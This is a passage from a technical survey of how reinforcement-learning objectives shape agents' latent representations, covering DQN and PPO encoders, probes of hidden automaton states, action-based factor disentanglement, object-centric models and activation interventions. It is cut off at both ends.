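Merging every state with its mirror image gives a smaller task, called the quotient. The quotient of the 2×2 grid has three states: the goal, the far corner, and the merged pair of cells next to the goal. A full table of Q-values for the grid has 16 entries, but the reflection pairs them, so at most eight values are distinct.

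Bisimulation is stricter and merges two states only if each action has equivalent results in both. It can't merge the two squares next to the goal, because moving up earns the reward from only one of them.

A person would probably describe the grid by row and column. The quotient state "next to the goal" leaves both of them open.

### The same encoder with two objectives

Halvagal and colleagues trained two agents on a maze that neuroscientists had used to study navigation in mice. Reaching the goal takes six two-way choices in a row. The agents saw the maze as an image from above. One learned with DQN, which estimates Q-values, and the other with PPO, which trains an action head and a value head. Their networks were identical up to the heads, and both agents solved the maze.

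The researchers then passed every position through both networks, subtracted the average latent state and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the DQN network, positions that were equivalent under the maze's symmetries had similar latent states, while positions that only shared a best move were not much more similar than other pairs. The pattern was reversed in the PPO network.

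PPO also learns values, and its value head uses the same encoder. Halvagal and colleagues conclude that the signal from the action head dominated. PPO's value estimates were also less accurate than DQN's.

The overlap between symmetric positions and positions with the same best move can't explain PPO's pattern. Of all pairs of positions, 2.4% are symmetric and 30% share a best move. Because 62% of the symmetric pairs also share a best move, an agent that grouped positions purely by symmetry would still show some similarity between positions with the same best move. But only 5% of the pairs that share a best move are symmetric.

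DQN and PPO also learn from different data. DQN reuses stored experience from older versions of its policy, while PPO uses only recent experience from its current policy. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the objective, the researchers trained a third agent with Deep SARSA($n$), which estimates values like DQN but learns from current experience like PPO. In a smaller maze with four choices, this agent's features grouped symmetric positions, as DQN's did.

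This is good evidence that the objective causes the difference, at least in small mazes. One weakness of the control is that the SARSA($n$) agent received extra rewards based on its distance to the goal. Symmetric positions are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may have made the grouping easier to learn.

### Similar is not identical

DQN's features can't be fully invariant to the symmetries, although the paper describes them as invariant. Suppose reaching the goal of the 2×2 grid earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving up is worth 1 from the bottom-right square and 0.9 from the top-left square, where the agent runs into a wall. No head can produce both values from the same latent state. In the labyrinth, 38% of symmetric pairs have different best moves, so their latent states must differ too. Two symmetric positions can share most of their features,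 but the remaining features must encode the direction of travel.

It is also unclear whether DQN responds to symmetry or to value, because, as Halvagal and colleagues note, the groups of symmetric positions in this maze coincide with the structure of its value function. The two groupings differ on the 5×5 grid discussed earlier. There, the cells $(1,3)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$ have the same action values, so a value-trained agent could merge all three, but no homomorphism merges $(2,2)$ with the others, because it is farther from the walls. Training on a grid like this would show which grouping DQN learns.

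### Beyond the maze

CartPole and the Atari game Pong have no simple exact quotient, so the researchers compared the features of states with those of their mirror images, flipped left to right in CartPole and top to bottom in Pong. Only DQN's features were more similar for mirrored states than for random pairs, and in Pong the effect was slight. PPO's features in Pong grouped states by action, but only in the later layers.

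In CartPole, both algorithms gave similar features to states with the same chosen action and opposing features to states with different actions. This is expected of an agent that needs the difference between its two action values. As in Acrobot, a feature that encodes the average of the two values should be the same in mirrored states.

Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether DQN's grouping helps an agent learn a new game. They trained agents on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong), replaced the head and continued training on another. With the earlier training, DQN's average score was higher in five of six pairings, and PPO's in one of six. But only one of DQN's five gains was larger than the standard deviation of the scores without earlier training, and for agents moved from Space Invaders to Pong, the average was 5.9 with earlier training and 11.8 without. With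 three seeds per pairing, this is weak evidence for a benefit. The comparison between DQN and PPO is also correlational, since nobody trained PPO to group symmetric states and checked whether its transfer improved.

A last experiment gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the maze as text. In all six text formats, the model's features grouped positions with the same best move. They grouped symmetric positions clearly only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree, and weakly when it listed the connections in the tree's order. The model received no reward training on the maze, so the result is about the effect of the input format.

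### Order in the task, disorder in the environment

The maze results suggest how a value manifold can be both smooth and hard to read. If the DQN agent's features were compressed to two numbers and plotted, equivalent positions in different branches would probably lie close together, and the points would run gradually from far from the goal to near it. Colouring the points by value would show a clean gradient, but colouring them by branch would show a mixture. The plot would be an orderly map of the quotient, but neither axis would correspond to row, column or branch.

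What an encoder can discard depends on what the head has to compute. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, an invented assembly line where an agent accepts or rejects one part at a time and accepting a defective part ends the episode. Under the best policy, the value depends only on how many parts are left. The most compressed encoder that still predicts value perfectly therefore merges sound and defective parts, and no good policy could use it. The most compressed encoder for choosing actions has two latent states, "accept" and "reject", and doesn't record how many parts are left. An agent that learns Q-values would have to encode both the number of parts left and whether the current part is defective, but it could still discard the part's shape.

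Garcin and colleagues found a similar split in real agents. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and compared a shared encoder with separate ones for the action network (the actor) and the value network (the critic). The table gives the change in information relative to the shared encoder.

| Information in the latent state | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
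|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Two other algorithms related to PPO specialised in the same way. The critic keeps information about which level is being played because future rewards depend on it, though a player would be unlikely to name "level 37" as a factor.

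The actor's encoder gained information about value even though nothing trained it to predict value. This is probably because a separate critic leads the policy to situations that differ more in value. The encoder extracted about the same share of the available information as before, but more was available. An objective can therefore change what an encoder represents by changing the data the agent collects.

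### Changing the reward

Agents trained with different algorithms also rely on different objects. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced each agent's output back to the pixels that influenced it and added up the influence of each object. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the influence in DQN and a related value-based algorithm, but about 20% in PPO and A2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm. Changing the bricks' colour reduced the value-based agents' scores to almost nothing but did not lower the others' scores.

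This fits the idea that a value learner tracks the bricks because they are the source of future reward, but Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to DQN's stored experience. The SARSA($n$) control suggests that data collection did not cause the difference in the maze, but Breakout had no such control.

Their second experiment changed only the reward. In one version of Pong, a second ball was a distractor that earned nothing. In another, hitting that ball with the paddle also earned a reward. The agents' reliance shifted to the second ball when hitting it was rewarded, and in tests where they could reach only one ball, they mostly chose the one they relied on more. But agents trained with the distractor still relied on it to some extent, so although value training allows an agent to ignore an irrelevant factor, it does not guarantee that the agent will.

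Reward can also make an agent sensitive to factors that a person would name. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They edited single features of game states and recorded how the agent's estimated value changed. An agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the tested states, the version with both a diamond and the pickaxe had a higher estimated value than the three versions that lacked one or both. If the four values were in random order, that version would rank first 25% of the time. In 82% of cases, the agent also valued nearby water most when its health and water were low.

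These edits show that the critic combines information about the diamond and the pickaxe. A latent state that encoded only whether there was a diamond the agent could mine now would pass the test, but it wouldn't reveal whether an unmineable diamond was in view. Similarly, the critic seems to use the nameable items in the inventory largely as a measure of progress. Replacing an early inventory with a late one lowered the estimated value in 89% of cases, apparently because a full inventory meant that the agent had already collected most of the available rewards.

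### Changing the number of goals

On the 5×5 grid, a second goal was enough to tell apart cells with equal values. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) measured how many goals an agent needs before its Q-values determine how the environment works. Their method, P-learning, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and searches for the transition rule that best satisfies the Bellman equation.

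In FourRooms, a grid of connected rooms, one goal was enough to recover the transitions when movement was deterministic, four when wind disturbed the agent, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. One goal can be enough because most reward functions give no two states the same combination of reward and value. If every state had its own value, a single value axis would identify the state in principle, but it would be barely readable because a person would need a lookup table to turn each value into a position.

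More surprisingly, in the continuous task Reacher, which simulates an arm, four position goals were enough to recover accurate dynamics, including for variables that the rewards did not directly depend on. In MountainCar, another continuous task, agents with position goals and agents with velocity goals gave nearly identical models. This makes sense because a variable can affect value through the dynamics even if the reward does not directly depend on it. For example, a car's speed affects whether it will reach a position.

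P-learning uses the Q-values, policies and reward functions together. It doesn't show whether any single latent state contains the same information, or in what form.

Networks trained for other goals offer a comparison. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two networks that simulate Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores almost as well as nonlinear ones. These networks have to predict what happens to objects whether or not those objects affect reward. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that transformers trained on two tasks about the same set of cities formed more regular representations than those trained on one, although the study did not use reinforcement learning.

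### When reward teaches a hidden state

In all these games, the observation contains much of the relevant state, so an encoder might pass factors along without having learned that they matter. A stricter test hides the state so that the agent has to compute it. Allchin (2026) ran such a test in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using finite automata, which are simple machines that move between a few states as they read symbols.

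In one example, a machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability $c = 0.5$, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols and the time remaining, but never the machine's state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state (here, "even") and 0 otherwise.

Because the machine is known, one can calculate the best possible success rate by working backwards. With $r$ steps left in state $q$,

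$$V(q, r) = c \max_a V\big(\delta(q,a), r-1\big) + (1-c)\,\operatorname{mean}_a V\big(\delta(q,a), r-1\big),$$

where $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$. In the even-or-odd task, an agent that knows the state always wins if it controls the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise, so the best rate is 0.75. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the best.

Allchin scored agents on this normalised scale and trained a linear probe to predict the machine's state from their features. The network had a memory of 128 numbers and could learn the state perfectly with direct supervision, so a low probe score would reflect what it had learned from reward. The table shows how far the probe's accuracy exceeded the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

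| Task | Training | Score relative to the best | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Even or odd | A2C, five times longer | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Even or odd | PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Remainder after dividing by 3 | A2C | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Remainder after dividing by 3 | A2C, five times longer | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Remainder after dividing by 3 | PPO | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Remainder after dividing by 11 | PPO | 0.46 | 0.19 |
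| Sequence ends in 1000 | PPO | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The advantage of 0.34 on the second task is close to the 0.36 reached by a network that was also trained to predict the true state. The last row shows that an agent can play badly even when the state is easy to decode.

Whether PPO learned the state depended heavily on the machine's structure. In the even-or-odd machine, no symbol sends two different states to the same state, so the agent must remember the whole history in some form. Allchin calls such machines permutation automata. On 153 newly generated machines, PPO failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and in 20 of the 50 others. Failure means that the probe closed less than half the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy.

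A likely reason is that reward carries little information about early choices. In the even-or-odd task, a single random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent chose earlier. An early choice affects the odds only if the agent controls every later symbol, and with ten symbols left the chance of that is $0.5^{10}$, about 0.1%. This argument assumes that the agent doesn't yet respond to the symbols it sees, so it explains why learning starts slowly but doesn't prove that learning must fail.

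Agents rarely earned high reward without encoding the state. Of the 106 failures to encode it, only two reached 85% of the best score. Better observations also helped. In the task that used the remainder after division by 5, showing the agent the true state 10% of the time raised its score from 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe's advantage from 0.17 to 0.38, with the reward unchanged.

### Decodable, but not always used

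A probe can find information that the agent does not use, so Allchin also edited the features along the probe's direction and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed as the machine's rules predicted. In seven networks that had also been trained to predict the state, the symbol changed as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. In five ordinary PPO agents trained to end the sequence in 101, the figure ranged from 4% to 47%, and in two of them the edits worked no better than random ones. Probes could decode the state in this task, but only some of the agents clearly acted on it.

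The study also shows that an agent's behaviour can inflate probe results. Ten machines passed the probe test on the agent's own episodes but failed it when the symbols came from random play. For the remainder after division by 5, the share of the gap that the probe closed fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents visited nearly all the states, but unevenly, and patterns in their play probably made some states easier to guess. The overall conclusion held on random play, where the link between permutation automata and failure was slightly stronger.

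For pretrained models, the probe's score before reward training is an especially important baseline. In a small follow-up with the language model Qwen2.5-3B, a probe read the state with 87% accuracy on one short task before any reward training.

### The missing measurement

None of these experiments tests whether an axis matches a factor. Rotating an agent's latent space changes neither the cosine similarities nor the accuracy of a linear probe on all its axes. Beylier and colleagues start with individual units, but they add up the units' contributions before comparing agents.

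The maze agents would be a good place to look for meaningful axes. The first of their two fully connected layers has 128 units followed by ReLU, which breaks the rotational symmetry and could favour such axes. The researchers know the true position for every image, so they could score each unit against row, column, branch and distance to the goal without any new training. If the DQN units matched distance while the PPO units matched the best move, the objective would have shaped individual axes as well as the similarities between states.

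## Experiments: training designed to align axes with factors

The agents in the maze and automaton experiments learned from reward, and nothing in their training favoured giving a factor its own axis. Other researchers have changed the training to favour this. The most direct attempt in reinforcement learning is Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), which Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues designed to find factors from the effects of an agent's actions, without using reward.

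### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Their example is a desk lamp with two switches. One turns the lamp on or off, and the other changes the bulb between warm and cold light. Left alone, the lamp occasionally changes its power or colour.

Suppose the power changes with probability 0.95 when its switch is pressed and 0.05 when it isn't, while the colour changes with probability 0.05 whether or not the switch is pressed. A change in both then has probability 0.95 × 0.05 after a press and 0.05 × 0.05 without one, a ratio of 19. If only the power changes, the ratio is still 19, because the colour's probability cancels. The ratio therefore depends only on whether the power changes, and the ratio for the other switch would likewise depend only on whether the colour changes.

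ACF applies the same comparison to images. The agent needs a null action $a_0$ that leaves the environment to evolve naturally. The image $x$ is an unknown function of the true state $s$, smooth and invertible, so the density of the next image is

$$T(x' \mid x, a) = c(x')\,T(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $c(x')$ describes how that function stretches or squeezes volume near $x'$. The learner doesn't know $c(x')$, but it is the same for every action. If action $a$ affects only factor $j$, then

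$$\log \frac{T(x' \mid x, a)}{T(x' \mid x, a_0)} = \log \frac{T_j(s_j' \mid s, a)}{T_j(s_j' \mid s, a_0)}.$$

The unknown term cancels, as does every factor that the action leaves alone.

The learner doesn't have to compute the densities. An ideal classifier that tells transitions under $a$ from transitions under $a_0$ has this log ratio as its score, after a correction for how often the agent chooses each action. ACF trains such classifiers and requires each score to be a sum over latent axes,

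$$\sum_i \big[E_i(z_i', a, z) - E_i(z_i', a_0, z)\big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the current and next latent states and each $E_i$ is a small network that sees only one axis of $z'$. Two more losses keep the latent state informative. A forward loss trains the same networks to pick out the true next state from those of other transitions, and an inverse loss trains them to work out which action the agent took.

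### The theorem and its missing step

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the latent space is axis-aligned under these conditions:

- The state space is connected, and both the observation function and the encoder are smooth with smooth inverses.
- For every factor, at least one action changes its next-state distribution compared with doing nothing.
- The networks $E_i$ correctly describe how the latent axes change.
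- For every action, the difference between its score and the null action's score varies with at most one latent axis.

The proof depends on the last condition, the sparsity condition. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the latent axes with respect to the factors. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log ratio with respect to the next factors is $J^\top$ times its gradient with respect to the next latent state. If an action affects only factor $j$, the gradient with respect to the factors has a single nonzero entry. Under the sparsity condition, the gradient with respect to the latent state also has a single nonzero entry, at some axis $r$. Row $r$ of $J$ must then have a single nonzero entry, so axis $r$ depends on factor $j$ alone. Because the derivatives are continuous and the state space is connected, each axis matches the same factor throughout the state space.

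The paper doesn't prove that training produces a sparse solution. It conjectures that the classifiers encourage one by competing to capture what makes each action distinct.

A simple case shows why this step matters. Suppose two factors have Gaussian noise of equal variance, and an action shifts the mean of the first. The log ratio is then linear in $s_1'$. After a 45° rotation, $s_1' = (z_1' - z_2')/\sqrt{2}$, so the log ratio is still a sum of one term per axis. A classifier that distinguishes the action from the null action would be exactly as accurate as before, and the noise would have the same distribution in the new coordinates. The rotated encoder meets every condition except sparsity. ACF's loss also uses transitions from all the other actions as negative examples, which might give the two encoders different losses, but there is no proof that it favours the true axes.

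### Results from pixels

The main tests used 32 × 32 pixel images from Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey, with 150,000 transitions per experiment and five random seeds. ACF outperformed all three baselines: the contrastive form of nonlinear ICA, the mechanism-sparsity method of Lachapelle and colleagues, and Markov State Abstractions, which learns from forward and inverse prediction without trying to separate factors.

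FourRooms was hard for the baselines because the agent has an orientation. Moving forward changes its horizontal position when it faces east and its vertical position when it faces north. The mechanism-sparsity method fits one graph of effects for all states, and it had trouble converging. ACF lets the factor an action affects depend on the state.

On DoorKey, the hardest task, ACF's average matched score was 0.565 (0 means no match and 1 means a perfect match). Its off-diagonal score, which measures leakage between axes, was 0.250 (0 means no leakage).

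The latent space for DoorKey has seven axes. Part of the shortfall comes from the door's vertical coordinate, which no action changes and which ACF failed to recover. The mechanism-sparsity method partly recovered the door's position because it can also use the way factors depend on one another. If each axis is paired with one factor, completely missing one coordinate would lower an otherwise perfect average only to 0.86. ACF's reported average implies that the other six factors averaged 0.66 if the door coordinate scored 0, so "recovered" is a generous description of the overall DoorKey result.

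Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on DoorKey:

| Version | Matched score | Off-diagonal score |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.565 | 0.250 |
| Without the action classifiers | 0.508 | 0.235 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 | 0.192 |
| Without the policy loss | 0.463 | 0.230 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.199 | 0.103 |
| Separate networks per axis, with the losses of Markov State Abstractions | 0.486 | 0.264 |

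The version without the forward loss has the least leakage, but only because its axes carry little information about anything.

Removing the classifiers, the part that implements the lamp idea, lowered the matched score by only 0.057. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.042 with them and 0.077 without them, so the drop could easily be chance. The inverse loss may explain why the classifiers matter so little. The odds it assigns to an action against the null action depend on the same sum of differences $E_i(z_i', a, z) - E_i(z_i', a_0, z)$, so training the network to identify the action already teaches it much of what the classifiers would. The ablation is better evidence for giving each axis its own network than for any particular way of comparing actions.

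The experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a connected, continuous state space, because DoorKey, FourRooms and Taxi have discrete grids. They leave open whether the methods work in practice when the true factors are unknown. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter settings per method and task, and if they ranked the settings by the factor scores, they needed to know the true factors to choose among them.

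ACF would not separate the four factors of Acrobot, because every torque other than the null action accelerates both joints.

### An earlier attempt: factors an agent can control

The idea that control reveals factors is older. Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, trained an agent to discover changes it could make in its own latent state, together with a policy for making each one. A vector $\phi$ represents an intended change. The reward for the policy is its selectivity,

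$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{A(h', h, \phi)}{\mathbb{E}_{\varphi}[A(h', h, \varphi)]}\right],$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the latent states before and after the policy runs, and $A$ measures how closely the actual change $h' - h$ matches the intended one. The policy earns a high reward when the result matches its own $\phi$ much better than it matches the alternatives $\varphi$.

In a small maze with a two-dimensional latent space, the agent learned four latent changes that corresponded to moving left, right, up and down. Thomas and colleagues had added a duplicate "up" action and a diagonal one to make the task harder. The agent gave both "up" actions the same latent change and did not treat the diagonal as a separate factor. A plot of the latent states directly showed the agent's position.

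The plotted directions for horizontal and vertical movement only had to be at right angles to each other. In this experiment, $A$ depended on the distance between $h'$ and $h + \phi$, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The network that produced $\phi$ also tended to place the changes at the corners of a square. If moving right changes the latent state by $(1, 1)$ and moving up changes it by $(-1, 1)$, each latent axis mixes horizontal and vertical position equally. Position would then be linearly decodable but not axis-aligned. This fits the later assessment by Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues that this work had limited success in aligning a 2D grid with the truth.

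A second version gave each latent axis its own policy, so rotating the axes would now change the objective. On a grid with two movable handwritten digits and eight actions, each of the four digit coordinates had at least one axis that varied almost linearly with it. But training was generally unstable. The network that generated changes often ended up producing only a few different ones, and Thomas and colleagues had to tune many settings.

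### Asking people to compare images

A person can also supply the missing information by comparing images. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) uses questions such as "in which image is the door opened wider?", which people can answer without measuring the door's angle. For each pair of images and each factor $k$, the label is 1 if the factor is smaller in the first image and 0 otherwise. Training ties each factor to its own latent axis, so an encoder that mixed the door's angle with the lighting would fit the labels badly.

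The experiments used a simulated robot arm that pushes or lifts objects and opens doors. The comparison model was a variational autoencoder (VAE), trained without labels. The table gives the correlation between each factor and its latent axis, or the best-fitting axis for the VAE.

| Factor in the pushing task | VAE | With ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Object's horizontal position, one object | 0.78 | 0.97 |
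| Object's vertical position, one object | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| First object's horizontal position, three objects | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| First object's vertical position, three objects | 0.15 | 0.92 |

With three objects, changing light and nine factors in all, 1,024 labelled pairs were enough for correlations of at least 0.80. With 128 pairs, the correlation for one object's vertical position was only 0.32. The method still worked when 5% of the answers were wrong, but at 10% the correlations fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.7. On photographs of a real robot with five blocks, correlations with the blocks' positions ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75.

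The user then chose the axes relevant to later tasks, such as those for an object's position, and the agent practised reaching goals it set itself along only those axes. Its reward was the negative squared distance to the goal along those axes. It learned faster than agents that practised on goals from a VAE's latent space, and its advantage grew as the scenes became more complicated.

Two comparisons help to explain the gain. One agent kept the VAE's goals but measured distance in the aligned space, and it improved only slightly and only on the harder tasks. Choosing sensible goals therefore mattered more than how the agent measured progress towards them. Another agent used a VAE that was also trained to predict exact factor labels. This agent did worse than the one with ranked pairs, although its labels contained more information. Training a VAE to predict a factor makes that factor decodable,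 but doesn't let the agent vary it while ignoring the lighting.

This is the clearest case of alignment helping an agent earn reward, and it depended on a person naming the factors first. The labels also came before reinforcement learning, so the encoder could fail on situations the agent discovered later.

### Scoring the axes of a task representation

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) measured both alignment and reward. In offline meta-learning, an agent learns from stored data on many related tasks and must then handle a new one. A context encoder reads transitions from a task and summarises the task in ten numbers, which the policy receives along with the latent state.

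One set of tasks uses a simulated cheetah and varies two factors, the length of its torso and the speed at which it has to run. Both stay constant within a task, so the ten axes describe which task the agent faces, unlike the axes of an Acrobot plot, which describe the agent's state within a task.

The researchers compared several ways of training the context encoder:

- *Contrastive learning* puts data from the same task close together and data from different tasks far apart.
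- *Reconstruction* predicts the next state and reward.
- *Temporal consistency* predicts latent states and rewards over several steps.

The first comparison used each earlier method in its original form. A second comparison gave all its methods the same latent state, so only the training of the context encoder differed. Scores and returns are averages over six seeds on new tasks within the training range.

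| Training of the context encoder | DCI disentanglement | InfoMEC compactness | Return, original methods | Return, same latent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (FOCAL, an earlier method) | 0.33 | 0.02 | 852 | 940 |
| Reconstruction | 0.36 | 0.18 | 832 | not tested |
| Temporal consistency | 0.45 | 0.23 | not tested | 942 |
| Temporal consistency and contrastive | 0.50 | 0.24 | 945 | 945 |

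Most of the gain on this task probably came from the better latent state rather than from better-separated factors. Separating the factors better appears to bring more reward in the first column of returns, but not in the second, where the contrastive method has the same latent state as the others. That change raised its return by 88 and almost removed the advantage over it, even though its context encoder was trained the same way as before.

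It is also doubtful that the axes are aligned in any useful sense. If each axis were a random mixture of length and speed, and a factor's importance were proportional to its squared weight in the mixture, the average DCI disentanglement would be about 0.44. Decision trees tend to rely on whichever axes fit best, so scores computed from them might be higher. A score of 0.50 with two factors is therefore close to what a random orientation could produce, and the comparison includes no randomly rotated representation as a baseline. The low compactness scores suggest that information about each factor is spread over several axes.

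The training objectives give little reason to expect individual axes to align with length and speed. Contrastive learning depends only on distances between task representations, which rotation does not change, and the networks that receive the ten numbers can undo a rotation in their first layer. The rise in explicitness, from 0.75 with contrastive learning alone to 0.87 with both objectives, is a more convincing improvement. It indicates that length and speed became easier to decode from all ten axes together.

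### Separate slots for separate objects

Todorov and Sabatelli suggest combining their bottleneck with encoders that represent objects separately. Most such encoders use slot attention, which *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as a fixed number of latent vectors, called slots, competing for parts of the input.

The competition works through a set of weights. An ordinary image network first turns the image into one feature vector per location. The weight of slot $j$ at location $n$ is

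$$w_{nj} = \frac{\exp(k_n^\top q_j)}{\sum_l \exp(k_n^\top q_l)},$$

where $k_n$ comes from the features at that location and $q_j$ from the slot. The weights at each location add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain influence there only if the others lose it. Each slot then updates itself from a weighted average of the features it has won, and the process repeats a few times. In Freeway, one slot might end up with the agent and others with individual cars.

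This separates the agent's position from a car's position, whereas an ordinary encoder could mix the two in a single number. But each slot is still a vector, and the agent's position, shape and colour can be spread across all its axes. The network that reads the slots can undo a rotation applied equally to every slot vector, so the argument about value heads also applies within each slot. The order of the slots may also vary between episodes, so the third number in the second slot could belong to a different car in another episode.

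An ordinary bottleneck after the slots would undo much of the separation between objects. If the encoder's outputs are the slots placed end to end, Todorov and Sabatelli's random matrix $B$ mixes all the objects in every latent axis, unless training arranges the slots to prevent it. A separate bottleneck for each slot would keep the objects apart but still leave the axes within each slot undetermined.

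Tests of slots rarely look at single axes. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) passes the slots through a small network to a language model, which answers questions about the image. A linear probe is a simple case of this kind of test. Both show whether the slots contain an object's colour in a usable form, but rotating the axes within the slots wouldn't change the best possible result.

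### Objects with labelled axes

A designer can choose in advance what some axes of each object's representation should mean. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) built DLPWM, a world model that describes a scene as a set of particles. Each particle has separate numbers for its position in the image, depth, scale and transparency, plus a vector for its appearance. The position numbers have an intended meaning, but the individual axes of the appearance vector have none assigned, as in a slot.

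The experiments compared DLPWM with DreamerV3, a widely used world model with a single latent state for the whole scene, on tasks where a robot arm lifts an object. In a test with objects of various shapes and colours, DLPWM reconstructed images with lower perceptual error than DreamerV3 (0.066 against 0.102). The advantage persisted for two combinations of shape and colour absent from training. DLPWM predicted future images about as accurately as DreamerV3.

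The policies earned less reward than DreamerV3 with either of two ways of combining the particles. In both cases, the arm learned to reach the object but had trouble grasping and lifting it. Each configuration had only two seeds.

To look for a cause, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm first touched the object. The object's position, scale and appearance numbers began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was near but the object had not yet moved. An axis can therefore have a fixed intended meaning and still give a wrong reading when accuracy matters most. They suspect that these shifts disrupt the policy and suggest also giving it a running average of each object's latent state, but they did not test whether that would restore the reward.

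Other researchers have reported gains from object-centric models on tasks involving relations between objects. But object-centric models differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides the meaning of their axes, so neither those gains nor DLPWM's losses show the effect of aligning axes with factors.

### Whether alignment brings more reward

The head of an ordinary value network can undo a rotation of the latent axes, so aligning the axes with factors should by itself make little difference to the network's value estimates. Alignment can help when another part of the system treats the axes separately, as the robot did when it chose goals along some axes and ignored others.

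Planning with a factored model, the original motivation for ACF, is another such case. With five factors of ten values each, there are 100,000 states, and a full transition table for one action has $10^{10}$ entries. If the next value of each factor depends on only two current factors, five tables with 1,000 entries each are enough. Rotated axes would generally lose this advantage, because each would depend on most of the others. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues measured only how well ACF recovers factors, so it is unknown whether a score of 0.565 is good enough for efficient planning.

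In a very narrow bottleneck, alignment could make value estimates worse. On the 5×5 grid with one goal, a single axis for $x+y$ determines the optimal value exactly, while an axis aligned with $x$ could explain at most 45% of the variance in value over the 24 cells outside the goal. The agent might not lose any reward, since it could move left to the wall and then down. But forcing the axis to match a coordinate would conflict with minimizing the value loss.

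None of these experiments sets up that conflict. ACF learns from actions, the robot's encoder learns from ranked images, and DLPWM and the context encoders learn mainly by predicting or distinguishing data. All of them learn a representation of the state or the task with many more dimensions than the two in an Acrobot bottleneck. Their results show what additional training signals can do, but provide little evidence about the axes that a value loss alone would produce.

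To isolate the effect of alignment on reward, one could train an encoder with ACF, freeze it, and give its latent state to one group of agents. A second group would receive the same latent state after a fixed random rotation. Both groups would have the same information and the same distances between states, so a consistent difference in reward would have to come from the orientation of the axes.

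## Interventions: changing the latent state and watching the result

Researchers can find out what a latent state does by changing it partway through a trained network's computation, running the remaining layers, and seeing how the output differs. They call this edit an intervention, and it is quicker than retraining agents. It can show whether the network uses a factor that a probe can read, as in Allchin's tests on hidden automata.

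### Readable but not used

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, give an example of the gap. Three language models had to cross 5×5 grids, seeing only the four neighbouring cells at each step and remembering those they had already seen. The researchers trained a linear probe on each model's internal activations to predict how good each move was, given the map so far. In 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first while the model preferred a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2%.

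Editing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. A different edit worked more consistently, especially in later layers. It added the change in activations that the researchers had measured when the values changed, for example between two matching prompts, one with a cell blocked and the other with it free. In a simulated shopping task, using the probe to find the better option and this edit to promote it raised the largest model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

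The best direction for reading a factor can differ from the best direction for changing it, even with two latent axes, because an edit along the reading direction can also change other factors. Suppose Acrobot's shoulder angle $\theta_1$ and elbow angle $\theta_2$ are encoded as $h_1 = \theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $h_2 = \theta_2$. A probe for the shoulder angle learns $\theta_1 = h_1 - h_2$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Turning the shoulder by 0.2 radians with the elbow angle fixed moves the latent state by $(0.2, 0)$. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 0.2 is $(0.1, -0.1)$, which also changes the elbow angle by −0.1 radians.

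### A car on a string

The interpretability company Goodfire argues that edits often fail because they follow a straight line while the network's own states lie on a curve. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* uses the example of Mountain Car, the task of driving a car out of a valley. The network had no reward or goal and learned only to predict the next image from what it had seen and a randomly chosen action.

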